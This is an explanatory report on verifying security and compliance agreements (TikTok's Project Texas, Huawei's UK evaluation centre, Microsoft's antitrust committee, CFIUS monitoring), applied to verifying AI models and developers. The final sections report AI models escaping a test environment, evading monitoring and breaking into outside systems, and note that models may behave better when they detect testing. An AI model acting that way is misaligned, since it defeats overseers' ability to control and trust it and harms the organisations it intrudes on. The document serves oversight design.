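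2. Sorted data. "Protected" data, such as passwords and private details, could reach ByteDance only under special procedures. "Public" data, such as published videos, could leave freely. So could "excepted" data, which included certain defined fields and anything users had agreed to share.
3. A guarded boundary. The American software company Oracle would host the US service in its cloud and watch what crossed the boundary, using automated checks and human spot checks.
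4. Code review. Oracle and a second inspector, approved by CFIUS, would read TikTok's source code in secure rooms called transparency centers. Oracle would have one day to report a critical threat to USDS, CFIUS and a compliance monitor.
5. Signed software. Oracle would digitally sign code that passed. Unsigned code could not run, and Oracle would deliver the app to the Apple and Google stores.
6. A shutdown power. The government could order TikTok to suspend the US service if it ran unreviewed code or broke the rules on protected data.

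The fifth part was meant to connect the code Oracle had reviewed with the app on people's phones. Only Oracle could produce its signature, which would no longer match the file if anyone altered it afterwards. But if ByteDance compiled the app and gave it to Oracle to sign, the signed app could contain instructions that weren't in the reviewed source code. Oracle could prevent this by compiling the reviewed code itself and sending that version to the app stores. TikTok's briefing, as Perault and Sacks report it, covered signing and delivery but not who would compile the code.

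Few companies have offered a government as much outside checking as TikTok did. Besides Oracle and the code inspector, it planned for a data deletion auditor, a cybersecurity auditor, a compliance monitor and an annual compliance auditor. TikTok expected to spend $1.5 billion setting up USDS and between $700 million and $1 billion a year running it.

### What TikTok built, and what reportedly leaked

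TikTok started carrying out the plan without waiting for the government to sign. *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?* (Perault, 2024) described its progress as of May 2024. The account relies on what TikTok told Perault, and the university center he directed was partly funded by TikTok. By then USDS had grown from about 700 employees to more than 2,000, and every American user was connected to a version of TikTok that ran in Oracle's environment. Oracle was reviewing code in Maryland, Colorado, Britain and Australia, and it could cut off all data flows and disable the app in the United States.

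Other parts were unfinished. TikTok had not deleted all the older American data on its foreign servers, and Oracle had not completed a "wrapper" around the app that would have let it watch the software more closely. USDS had no independent board because the government had not approved the nominees. It also had no compliance monitor or annual auditor because there was no agreement for them to check. TikTok had paid for most of the inspection equipment, but only the government could review the findings and impose penalties, and no agency had agreed to receive a warning if Oracle found a threat.

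Meanwhile, former employees and journalists described leaks. *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on TikTok's future, recounts several of these allegations. Former employees disclosed that staff had shared American users' data on internal messaging systems that ByteDance employees in China could open. According to Forbes, ByteDance employees misused American data even after TikTok had set up USDS, and recordings of meetings suggested that ByteDance still had considerable control over USDS. A congressional committee also collected reports that ByteDance employees had used the app's data to track the locations of particular Americans.

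These remain allegations, and the court said its decision did not depend on the press reports. The government also told the court it had no information that China's government had obtained American users' data, according to XM's *US DOJ asks court to reject TikTok challenge to crackdown law*. Still, the messaging allegation points to a weakness in any monitored boundary. Oracle could watch traffic between its cloud and the outside world, but would probably miss an employee who read a user's details off a screen and typed them into a chat with a colleague in Beijing.

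### Two billion lines of code

The government rejected the final draft, and in April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned in the United States. The volume of code was one of the government's reasons. In a court declaration quoted by Complete Music Update (2024), Justice Department official David Newman said ByteDance had told the government that TikTok's source code ran to 2 billion lines, compared with about 50 million for Windows. Oracle estimated that it would need three years to review all the code, even if ByteDance stopped its regular changes.

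TikTok's draft gave Oracle 180 days for its first review. A thousand reviewers would each have had to read about 11,000 lines a day to cover 2 billion lines in that time. TikTok replied that Oracle could use standard industry methods to speed up the work. This is reasonable up to a point, since automated tools can search for code that sends data abroad, and after the first review Oracle would mainly have needed to examine the changes. But someone hiding a harmful feature would also know about those tools, and could spread the feature across several innocent-looking updates.

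In its December 2024 ruling, the D.C. Circuit called the adequacy of Oracle's review a matter of judgment and deferred to the government's view without deciding who was right. It treated the other disputes the same way. The judges accepted that Project Texas would reduce the risks to some extent, but they would not second-guess officials who said they lacked both the "requisite trust" in ByteDance and the visibility and resources to monitor it. The case therefore does not prove that code review cannot work, even though the Supreme Court upheld the law the following month.

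Newman's figures also distract from a better argument that the government made. Officials said that even if Oracle could verify every line of code, China could still influence Americans through the app's commercial features, and a code review would not reveal it. TikTok's staff could promote or suppress individual videos, practices they called "heating" and "filtering". The code for heating a video is the same whether an employee uses it to promote a pop concert or propaganda, so an inspector would need to see which videos employees chose and why. The plan gave Oracle and USDS a role in reviewing those decisions, but the government doubted that USDS staff would resist pressure from ByteDance.

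Officials were also unhappy with the shutdown power, which TikTok called a remedy of unparalleled magnitude for a CFIUS agreement. The government could use it only after specified breaches, and would have had to detect a breach first. Officials wanted to be free to act on their own assessment of the risk, including secret intelligence. TikTok was offering verification that it followed certain rules, while the government was worried about harm that might not break any of them.

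### What the joint venture kept

In January 2026 ByteDance transferred control of TikTok's US business to a joint venture whose main investors include Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake. ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%. The new company preserved much of Project Texas, including the USDS name, the storage of American data in Oracle's cloud, and Oracle's role in checking the software. It also promised to retrain the recommendation system, which chooses the videos, on American users' data.

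Critics had predicted this, and Bloomberg Government's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) noted that Oracle and TikTok had already spent years and billions of dollars on a similar arrangement. The government nonetheless accepted the new one. On July 16, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion allowing federal employees to use the app, according to *DOJ clears TikTok for federal employees as Trump Cabinet joins app* (2026). The department reasoned that the ban on government devices covered only versions of TikTok from companies that ByteDance controls. It also described TikTok as independent of ByteDance, with updated algorithms, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026). The White House lifted the device ban in August.

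So the government accepted much the same technical checks once it was satisfied about who owned the company, which suggests that the checks had never been the main obstacle. However, Oracle now owns part of the business whose software it inspects. Anthropic's rule that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates would disqualify Oracle.

### Huawei and the missing link between code and product

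Britain had been inspecting a Chinese company's code for much longer. In 2010 Huawei, which makes equipment for phone networks, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury. Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff, who held British security clearances and examined the company's source code and hardware for flaws. In 2014 the government added an oversight board, led by a senior official from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The board published an annual report on whether the centre's work had reduced the risk to national security.

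The early reports were mostly reassuring. In 2018, however, the board said it could give "only limited assurance", and its 2019 report repeated this and found no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. The centre's engineers had Huawei's source code, and in 2018 alone they reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies. But the engineers could not be confident that this was the code used to build the software in British networks.

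Inspectors can compile the source code and compare the result with the software Huawei shipped. If the two files are identical, the inspectors have shown build equivalence. But two builds of the same code often differ even when no one has tampered with them. Compilers may insert the date and time, or the name of the folder where a file was stored, and a newer version of the compiler may translate the same line differently. An inspector who finds thousands of small differences can't easily tell whether one of them is a hidden function.

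The remedy is a reproducible build. The company records the exact files, tools and settings it used, removes accidental variation, and shows that an outsider who follows the same steps gets the same file. Huawei struggled to do this because its build process was disorderly. When the centre tried to verify builds of several products, it found deeper flaws in how Huawei assembled its software. According to the 2019 report, Huawei had limited ability to understand what any given build contained.

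In one example from that report, the software for a mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, along with 304 partial copies. If researchers discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have to find and repair every affected copy, and an inspector who had approved one copy would have learned very little about the others.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects and thought poor engineering was enough to explain them. But poor engineering makes deliberate tampering harder to spot, since one more strange file hardly stands out. An AI developer that keeps careless records of its model versions would create the same difficulty for an evaluator, even if nobody there wanted to hide anything.

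The centre performed better than its ownership would suggest. Huawei paid for the checks, as the plants in Gujarat did, yet the board published reports that damaged Huawei's reputation. British officials led the board, and Huawei did not decide what the public was told. Outside auditors reviewed the centre's independence every year, and phone companies that used Huawei's equipment sat on the board and wanted to know about its flaws.

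In July 2020 the British government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was a new US sanction that cut Huawei off from American chip technology. Huawei would have had to redesign its products around other components. British officials had learned about the existing products through ten years of inspection, but they did not think they could vouch for the redesigned ones.

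### Microsoft's Technical Committee

The inspectors of TikTok and Huawei were looking for hidden dangers, while Microsoft's had a narrower job and made more progress. The US government and several states had sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows operating system monopoly. The final judgment of November 2002 required the company, among other things, to let competitors license the protocols (rules for exchanging messages) that Windows computers used to communicate with Microsoft's servers. Without accurate documentation of those protocols, a rival's server would not work properly with Windows.

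The judgment created a Technical Committee of three experts in software design to check Microsoft's compliance. The government side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Anyone who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year was ineligible. Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it an office on its campus, access to its source code and permission to interview employees. The committee could hire its own staff, and it reported to the government lawyers every six months, or immediately if it believed Microsoft had violated the judgment.

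Microsoft wrote thousands of pages of documentation, and it was difficult to tell whether they were correct. The committee's engineers built their own software from the documentation, tried to make it communicate with Windows, and recorded each place where the instructions were missing or wrong. They also compared the documentation with the messages that Windows sent. The two sides could then use the results of these tests, rather than argument alone, to judge whether the documentation was adequate.

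The documentation was so poor that in 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of it, and the court extended this part of the judgment. By the time the whole judgment expired in May 2011, Microsoft had published documentation that other companies could use, an unusually concrete result for a monitored agreement. It is much less clear whether this revived competition. Windows still dominated desktop computers, and the licensed protocols had contributed little to rivals such as smartphones and web services.

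The parties could not use the committee's findings as evidence in court, and its members could not testify. The government therefore had to gather its own evidence before it could punish Microsoft for a problem the committee had already found. The restriction may have made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk to the committee, and Microsoft usually fixed the documentation without resisting anyway.

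Judge Amit Mehta borrowed the idea of a technical committee in his 2025 judgment against Google. After finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, he ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors and created a committee to help carry out the order. Its members must have expertise in some combination of software engineering, information retrieval, artificial intelligence, economics, behavioral science, and data privacy and security. They may not have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before they serve, and may not work for either in the year after. Like Microsoft's committee, this one can see source code under a duty of confidentiality.

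Google's committee has a harder job than Microsoft's, which could test a protocol by building something that used it. Google's committee must help decide which companies qualify for the data and how to protect users' privacy when Google shares it, and no single test can settle those questions. An AI agreement would need engineers to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, and people with other expertise to judge whether a safeguard was good enough.

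### Is the deployed model the one that passed?

For AI, build equivalence means that the model a developer releases is the same one an evaluator tested. An evaluator might test a model in March and find it safe enough, and in April the developer might release a model with the same name. It may be the same model, a later version with extra training, or a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. Even a short round of additional training can weaken a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests, and users would have trouble noticing the change from its answers.

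Developers can already identify a model with a hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single number in the file produces a different string. The evaluator records the hash of the tested weights. Later, an inspector hashes the weights on the developer's servers and compares the two strings. The inspector doesn't need to understand or keep the weights.

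This takes very little effort, but it identifies only the file in front of the inspector. A developer could show the approved file and use another to answer customers. Huawei's inspectors had a similar problem, because they could not tell whether the phone networks were running the code they had read. A hash also cannot distinguish minor changes from major ones. If the developer compresses the weights to save memory, the hash changes completely, even if the model behaves almost identically.

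A stronger method would check which weights produced the answers. *TOPLOC*, a method for checking outsourced AI services, makes compact fingerprints of a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text. A checker who has the same model can rerun the text and compare fingerprints. The method tolerates small rounding differences between chips, and in its developers' tests it detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the checker needs a copy of the weights, so a developer that keeps its weights secret would have to trust someone else with them.

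### FlashProve

Anthropic, working with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, has built a prototype that removes this requirement. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the prototype, FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to one model and later prove that this model produced a particular reply. It uses a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a calculation was done correctly that reveals nothing about the secret inputs, in this case the model's weights.

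1. The provider publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
2. The model answers a request in the usual way.
3. Afterwards, the provider's computer works through the calculation again and produces a proof. The provider has to fix its record of the calculation in advance, and hash functions then choose unpredictable points at which to test it. A provider that used different weights would almost certainly fail.
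4. The user checks the proof against the published commitment on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights.

An evaluator could demand such proofs while testing a model. If customers or a regulator later received proofs that matched the same commitment, they would know that the answers they received came from the tested weights. One use Anthropic suggests is enforcing a rule that companies serve only approved models, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

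The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. On one high-end H100 chip, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens a second. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes a user about 17 seconds to check.

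Proving a reply takes about 72 times as much chip time as generating it, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. That is a large improvement since February, when *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best comparable proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary use. But no company would multiply its computing bill by 70 to prove every answer.

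It wouldn't have to. Because FlashProve works after the model has replied, a checker could choose a few replies at random and demand proofs only for those. Proving one request in every thousand would add about 7% to the chip time, if the requests were of similar length. Suppose a provider secretly used another model for a share *f* of its requests, and the checker chose *n* of them at random. The chance of catching at least one substitution would be:

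1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the provider substitutes 5% of replies, 100 checks have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one substitution. If it substitutes one in a thousand, the chance falls below 10%, and the checker would need about 3,000 checks to raise it to 95%. The provider must not know in advance which replies the checker will choose. A missing proof must also count as a failure, because otherwise the provider could claim to have lost the data whenever a check went badly.

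The limit on length is harder to get around. FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request, or very roughly 750 words. An AI agent that spends hours writing software may process hundreds of times as much, and a dangerous ability would matter most in that kind of use. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes early results from a rival prover that handles up to about 16,000 tokens, though on a much smaller model, with 31 billion parameters.

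FlashProve also has a build-equivalence problem. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol sound. But Pogorelec explains that the system exists in three forms (the research paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs) and that Anthropic does not promise they all match. Somebody has to compare them by hand. Outsiders can do this because the code is public, which they could not do with Huawei's code.

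| Method | What the checker can confirm | What the checker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | That two files are identical | Access to the stored file | The server may be running another file |
| Activation fingerprints, such as TOPLOC | That a known model produced a reply | A copy of the weights | Developers may refuse to share the weights |
| Cryptographic proof, such as FlashProve | That the committed model produced a reply | The published commitment and a proof | High cost and a short maximum length |

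All three methods concern only the weights, but a commercial AI product also includes hidden instructions, tools such as a web browser, and filters that block dangerous requests. A developer could serve the same model that passed the evaluation but switch off the filter that made it safe. An agreement would need separate checks on those parts. Most of them are conventional software, so source-code review with reproducible builds may suit them well.

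Proof of identity is still a good place for AI verification to start, because developers have reasons to want it too. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from a meeting on AI verification, calls it technically tractable and commercially useful. A developer could use the same proof it gives a regulator to detect whether an intruder or a disloyal employee had tampered with its servers. ByteDance had no comparable reason to want Oracle to read its code.

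### Are the logs complete?

Proving that one reply came from an approved model does not show which model produced the replies that weren't checked. A developer could run an unapproved model for its own staff, leave that work out of its logs, and pass every check on its public service. Like ZTE's accountants, the person reviewing the logs could not tell from them what had been left out.

Developers could make a log harder to edit by including in each new entry a hash of the one before and sending an outsider the latest hash every hour. If an employee later deleted an entry from the middle, the hashes would no longer match. However, this method can't detect events that were never recorded.

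One way for checkers to look for unrecorded events is to send test requests from accounts that look ordinary, then search the log for those requests. If the developer omits 5% of requests at random, 60 test requests have about a 95% chance of exposing the omissions. But these tests work only for services that the checker can reach, so covering internal use would require an insider's help.

The other way is to compare the log with outside records. Besides a cloud provider's bills, these could include a data center's electricity use or traffic through a gateway that another company runs, as in Project Texas. If the logged work accounts for only 80% of the computing time, the developer has to explain the rest. Such comparisons are imprecise because chips sit idle and jobs crash, so a small amount of hidden work could fall within the margin of error. The comparisons are more likely to reveal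 a secret training run that lasts for weeks than a handful of secret conversations.

### Why reading the weights is not like reading code

Even with a perfect answer to both questions, an inspector could learn less from a model's weights than Oracle or Huawei's inspectors could from source code. Source code consists of instructions that people wrote, so an engineer who finds a line that copies contact lists to a server in another country knows what the program will do and can quote the line in a report. A model's weights are billions of numbers that a training process adjusted automatically, and none of them is a written instruction to help with a cyberattack. Researchers can identify some of what particular parts of a model do, but they cannot list its abilities by reading the weights.

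TikTok's inspectors already faced a milder form of this problem. The recommendation system ranks videos with machine-learning models, so its rankings depend on its training data as well as its code. Oracle could have approved every line of code without knowing which political videos the system would favor. To find out, it would have had to create test accounts and check which videos they were shown.

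AI evaluators likewise have to learn about a model mostly by testing it, so they want to see versions from before and during training as well as the finished product. Identity checks can then show that the model in use is the one that was tested, but they do not make the test more reliable. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would for a customer, and every hash and proof would still match because the weights are the same.

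## How much a government can watch

A monitor's warning helps only if an official reads it and has the time and authority to respond. CFIUS offers the best evidence of how much a government can oversee, because its agencies supervise hundreds of agreements and Congress's auditors have examined their work.

GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) counted about five active mitigation agreements at the end of 2000 and almost 230 at the end of 2022. The number roughly quadrupled between 2012 and 2022. The agreements generally have no end date, so agencies had to supervise each year's new agreements as well as the old ones. The Departments of the Treasury, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice do most of this work.

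### What the agencies check

GAO read 19 agreements closely to see what tools they gave the government.

| What the agreement provided for | Agreements, out of 19 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff | 17 | The company had 14 days to nominate a security officer, who had to be a US resident with only US citizenship |
| Government inspection | 16 | Officials could enter sites, read records and interview employees |
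| Written policies | 11 | A communications policy limited what the company could tell its foreign owner |
| An outside monitor or auditor | 8 | A monitor reviewed on site how the company was replacing certain software |

Fewer than half of the agreements in the sample required an outsider, which suggests that the government relies mainly on people who work for the company, though the sample was too small to represent all the agreements.

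Before a site visit, officials agree on an agenda with the company. During the visit, they inspect the premises, go through records and systems, meet the managers and the security officer, interview some ordinary employees, and follow up on earlier problems. They often bring specialists from their own departments, such as Navy engineers, Army chemists or Energy Department physicists. Afterwards they write up the visit and tell the company what to fix. They told one company, for example, to update a policy and its training.

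A company that helps plan the agenda for a visit has time to tidy up, which Gujarat's plants did not have before a surprise re-check. An announced visit can still reveal a good deal, because a company can't easily rebuild its computer network in a week, and an employee may give an answer the managers did not expect.

### Twenty-seven agreements per officer

The Defense Department wanted each of its case officers to handle about 15 agreements, but GAO found that they were handling about 27. An officer who works 220 days a year can therefore give each agreement about eight days, compared with nearly 15 at the intended caseload. In that time the officer has to read the company's reports, approve its staff and policies, prepare visits and investigate violations.

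As a result, agencies made fewer visits than they intended. The Defense Department aimed for one or two a year for each agreement but did not have the staff. Treasury officials thought visits should generally happen at least once a year, but for many agreements they managed one about every three years. The Energy Department sometimes declined to lead monitoring of agreements in its own field, leaving the job to an agency with similar interests and more staff.

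Hiring more staff takes time, partly because of security clearances. Treasury set out to roughly double its monitoring staff by late 2024, but it had estimated how many people it needed without analyzing the workload. It also hadn't told the rest of the committee that it planned to take a more active role in monitoring.

The monitoring workload depends heavily on the kind of promise. An agreement to keep supplying a part to the military may require little more than checking that the company still makes it. Agreements about data and information security contain more measures and take more work to monitor. Homeland Security officials told GAO that older agreements used broad, simple language that was easy to monitor, while newer ones are more detailed and harder to monitor. Wording an AI company's promise precisely enough to check would therefore also require more people to monitor it. Defense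 officials added that a complex agreement is not necessarily more enforceable or effective.

Agreements also need the most attention at the start, when the company is appointing people and writing policies for the government to approve. If officials miss a deadline for reviewing a proposal, they can lose the chance to reject it. The work normally eases once the people and policies are in place, but it may never ease with an AI developer, whose models, tools and safeguards keep changing.

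### The Chinese telecom carriers

An older set of security agreements shows what can happen when a government signs an agreement and then barely monitors compliance. In June 2020 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Threats to U.S. Networks*, a report on Chinese state-owned carriers operating in the United States. Team Telecom, a group of officials from the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments, was supposed to monitor such carriers for security risks. It was separate from CFIUS and had no legal authority of its own.

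Team Telecom signed a security agreement with China Telecom's American subsidiary in 2007. The subcommittee found that officials had visited the company only twice since then, in 2017 and 2018. Another carrier, China Unicom's American subsidiary, had no security agreement.

The promises in the 2007 agreement were not the main problem, because even a short list gave the government grounds to act once officials investigated. When the Federal Communications Commission revoked China Telecom's license in October 2021, it found that the company had willfully broken two of the agreement's five provisions. Nobody can know whether a visit in 2008 would have found anything, but ten years without one gave the company little reason to expect that anybody would check.

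In April 2020, President Trump issued an executive order that made Team Telecom a formal committee and set deadlines for reviewing license applications. Those deadlines do not ensure that officials will inspect a company ten years after it receives its license. Applicants will complain if a review is slow, but a company that already has a license is unlikely to complain about a lack of inspections.

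### Deciding on a penalty

When CFIUS officials find a violation, the agencies monitoring the agreement can order the company to fix it, but all the committee's members must agree to a fine. GAO found that the committee had no written committee-wide procedure for reaching that agreement, no deadline for each step, and no method for settling disputes. Officials said this had delayed enforcement and taken up staff time. The committee could not easily count violations, because the agencies kept records differently and one reported incident might turn out to be several violations or none.

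By October 2023 CFIUS had publicly reported only two fines for breaking mitigation terms. One company paid $1 million in 2018 for repeated breaches, including failing to set up required security policies. Another paid $750,000 in 2019 for failing to restrict and monitor access to protected data. Treasury told GAO that the committee had imposed more fines in 2023 but had not yet published them.

CFIUS became more open in August 2024, when it published a list of its penalties since 2018 and named T-Mobile as the company that had paid $60 million. BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024) notes that naming the company broke with past practice. CFIUS concluded that T-Mobile's violations had harmed national security. T-Mobile said technical problems during its merger with Sprint had affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests,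 according to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024).

The violations ended in June 2021, but CFIUS did not send its first penalty notice until 2023, and the public learned of the fine more than three years after the last violation. The fine was also small for T-Mobile, equal to less than seven hours of its 2023 revenue of about $78.6 billion, and being publicly named may have hurt the company more.

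Another penalty from 2024 shows the risk of relying on people inside a company to watch it. One company's majority shareholders organized the removal of all its independent directors, which left the post of security director vacant and the board's security committee unable to work. The company paid $8.5 million. An AI developer could similarly disable the independent board committee, the fourth layer of the White House accord, by removing its members.

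On December 26, 2024, new rules raised the maximum fines. Until then, the limit for breaking an agreement was $250,000 or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, according to Crowell's *CFIUS Finalizes Regulations to Increase Penalties, Expand Subpoena Authority*. That limit applied to each violation, so CFIUS could already have fined a company like T-Mobile, whose merger was worth billions, far more than $60 million. The new formula matters more for small deals. The maximum is now at least $5 million and, as an article from the conference organizer ACI explains, can also be based on the value of the violator's interest in the American business. If an investor bought a stake for $2 million and it was worth $400 million when the violation occurred, the maximum fine would be $2 million under the old rules and $400 million under the new ones.

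The maximum penalty for lying to the committee also rose, from $250,000 to $5 million per false statement, according to Davis Polk's *Treasury finalizes rule expanding CFIUS monitoring and enforcement authority*. Earlier in 2024, a party that had submitted five material misstatements, including forged documents and signatures, paid $1.25 million, the maximum for five statements at the time. The same misstatements could now bring a penalty of up to $25 million.

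The rule also expanded the information that CFIUS can demand from companies and other people. Unlike higher limits, this might help the government discover violations, since a demand for records exposed ZTE's false letters.

Most violations never lead to a fine. If a first violation is accidental and does little harm, the agencies may send a letter recording it, which can count against the company if it breaks its terms again. They have used such letters even for a failure to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property. Colin Costello, a lawyer and former intelligence official on CFIUS, told MLex (2026) that most violations come to light when companies report themselves. Leniency therefore makes some sense, because a company that expected a large fine for every violation would have less reason to report one. But self-reporting works best when companies that stay silent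 run a real risk of being caught, which requires inspectors.

### Half as many visits

CFIUS made 79 site visits in 2024 and 40 in 2025, while the number of agreements barely changed, from 242 to 234. If the agencies had spread the visits evenly, each agreement would have had one about every three years at the 2024 rate and about every six at the 2025 rate. But the agencies concentrate their visits on complex or troubled agreements, so some companies probably go much longer without one.

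CFIUS did not explain the fall where it gave the figure in its annual report, but the official who introduced the report mentioned lapses in government funding and "considerable staffing shortages". Outside observers have offered several explanations.

*CFIUS at 50* (2026), the law firm Kirkland's review of the annual report, describes the fall in visits as more consistent with the funding lapses than with a change in policy. But the shutdown in the autumn of 2025 lasted 43 days. At the 2024 rate, the agencies would have made about nine visits in that time, so the shutdown accounts for at most about a quarter of the fall of 39 visits.

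*Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points to staff losses and turnover, extra duties, and early pauses on spending and travel. It also reports that several newer programs, such as controls on American investment abroad and on exports of sensitive data, compete for the same small group of experienced officials. Losing these officials could explain a much larger drop, because one who leaves or moves to another program is absent all year.

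MLex suggests that 2024 was the unusual year. The Biden administration had promised more visits, and staffing for Treasury's CFIUS program had grown from 88 full-time positions to 122 in a year. The other four years in MLex's comparison averaged 39 visits, almost exactly the 2025 figure. The Trump administration also wants less open-ended oversight. Its 2025 investment policy called for companies to take concrete steps within a fixed time instead of accepting permanent duties.

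Staffing and policy probably both contributed. Either way, the number of visits depended on budgets and an administration's priorities, even though the companies' promises had not changed. An AI agreement could protect inspections better by setting a yearly minimum and charging the developer for them. The Trump administration's preference for one-time fixes would not suit most AI promises, because a developer that tests one model thoroughly still has to test the next.

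As of July 2026, CFIUS's public list included no fines from 2025 or 2026. Given how long the T-Mobile case took, fines for violations in 2025 could still appear. Some procedures have improved. At the time of GAO's review, Homeland Security wrote no separate compliance plans for its agreements, and Justice officials thought Treasury kept them. CFIUS now reports that every active agreement from 2025 has such a plan, and the committee has a shared system for tracking cases. Treasury has also created an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists, mainly to examine foreign investments rather than to check existing agreements.

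### How many people would AI oversight need?

At the Defense Department's intended caseload, one officer could supervise agreements with six AI developers and have room for nine more, but an agency that wanted to keep up with the technology would need far more staff. Suppose each developer releases four major models a year and makes one change a week that could affect safety, such as an updated model, a new tool for its agents or a weaker filter. Suppose also that the agency visits each developer every month. The times below are illustrative.

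| Task | Number a year | Working days for each | Total working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a first look at a weekly change | 312 | 3 | 936 |
| Test a major model (five people for 20 days) | 24 | 100 | 2,400 |
| Visit a developer (four people for three days, including preparation) | 72 | 12 | 864 |
| Total | | | 4,200 |

If each employee has 150 days a year for this work after leave, training and meetings, the agency needs 28 people, plus managers and lawyers. At $400,000 each, including overheads, the 28 would cost about $11 million a year, excluding computing. That is a small sum for a government, but most of them would need skills that AI companies also want.

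The average doesn't account for busy periods. Testing would occupy 16 of the 28 staff, enough for three teams of five. If four developers released major models in the same month, one would have to wait or the agency would have to cut its tests short. An agreement that lets a developer proceed when the government misses a deadline would make this worse, because developers could get less scrutiny by releasing models at the same time.

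The estimate also depends on how long the first look at each weekly change takes. If it took ten days instead of three, the agency would need about 43 people. If the agency instead gave the full ten days to a randomly chosen fifth of the changes, it would need about 26. If a full review always finds the problem, a developer that made ten harmful changes in a year would then have an 89% chance of being caught at least once. A single harmful change would have only a 20% chance of being caught, so the agency should always review the most dangerous kinds of change and sample the rest.

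Software could reduce the work further. If automated tools cut the first look from three days to half a day, the agency would need about five fewer people. But it would have to be careful about using a developer's own model to check that developer, and people would still have to investigate whatever the tools flagged.

Companies can also do more of the routine work, as they do under CFIUS agreements. A developer could file a short, standard notice of every significant change, signed by a named employee. Officials would then know what had changed without having to search for it, but the notices would be attestations, so the agency would still have to compare some of them with the developer's records.

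### The AI institutes

Britain and the United States already employ people who can test frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, is much smaller. Congress provided up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, less than the imaginary agency's staff would cost.

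In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. These results suggest that a fairly small government team can do useful technical checks if a developer gives it good access.

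The British institute has enough technical staff to fill all 28 posts, but it could not simply reassign them. Many do research or build new tests, and without that work the inspectors' methods would soon be out of date. Checking whether a developer kept its promises is also a different job from testing a model. It involves reading release decisions, interviewing staff and finding out whether anyone switched off a safeguard.

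In 2025 both institutes tested models under voluntary arrangements, so developers could decide what to show them. CFIUS agencies usually have a contractual right to inspect, but they borrow many of their specialists from elsewhere in government. An AI regulator could also borrow specialists, with its own case officers leading inspections and experts from the institutes examining the models. It would need to reserve the experts' time in advance, because the institutes would probably be busiest when several developers were about to release new models.

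## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026, private evaluators began doing some of this checking inside AI developers' offices. These embedded evaluators use the developer's laptops, read its internal records and talk to its staff. They are AI's closest equivalent to a resident monitor such as Roscoe Howard at ZTE, although AI developers have let them in voluntarily, while ZTE had to accept Howard to escape a ban.

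### What a test from outside misses

Evaluators used to do most of their work over the internet. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, released in 2023. The evaluator sends prompts through an API, the connection that lets other software use a model, and studies the replies. Such a test can show that a model has the knowledge to attack a computer network, but not whether the developer's engineers have given the model access to their own network or whether anyone reads the alerts when it misbehaves.

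Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, lists three limits of testing only a model's final version. Developers often use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the most severe risks may arise then. Many risks depend as much on the controls and habits around a model as on the model itself. A model may also detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that tests of final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

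In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment, avoided the company's monitoring and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic later disclosed three cases in which its own models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing. These incidents all began inside the two developers, before an evaluator who checks only finished products would have arrived.

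An accurate outside test can also give the wrong impression of a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole an abstraction error. An auditor might approve a developer's best-known product and never see an internal tool with far broader permissions. The developer might loosen a filter a week after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat might still cause harm when software lets it take hundreds of steps in a row. The public product might be well defended while the stored weights are easy to steal.

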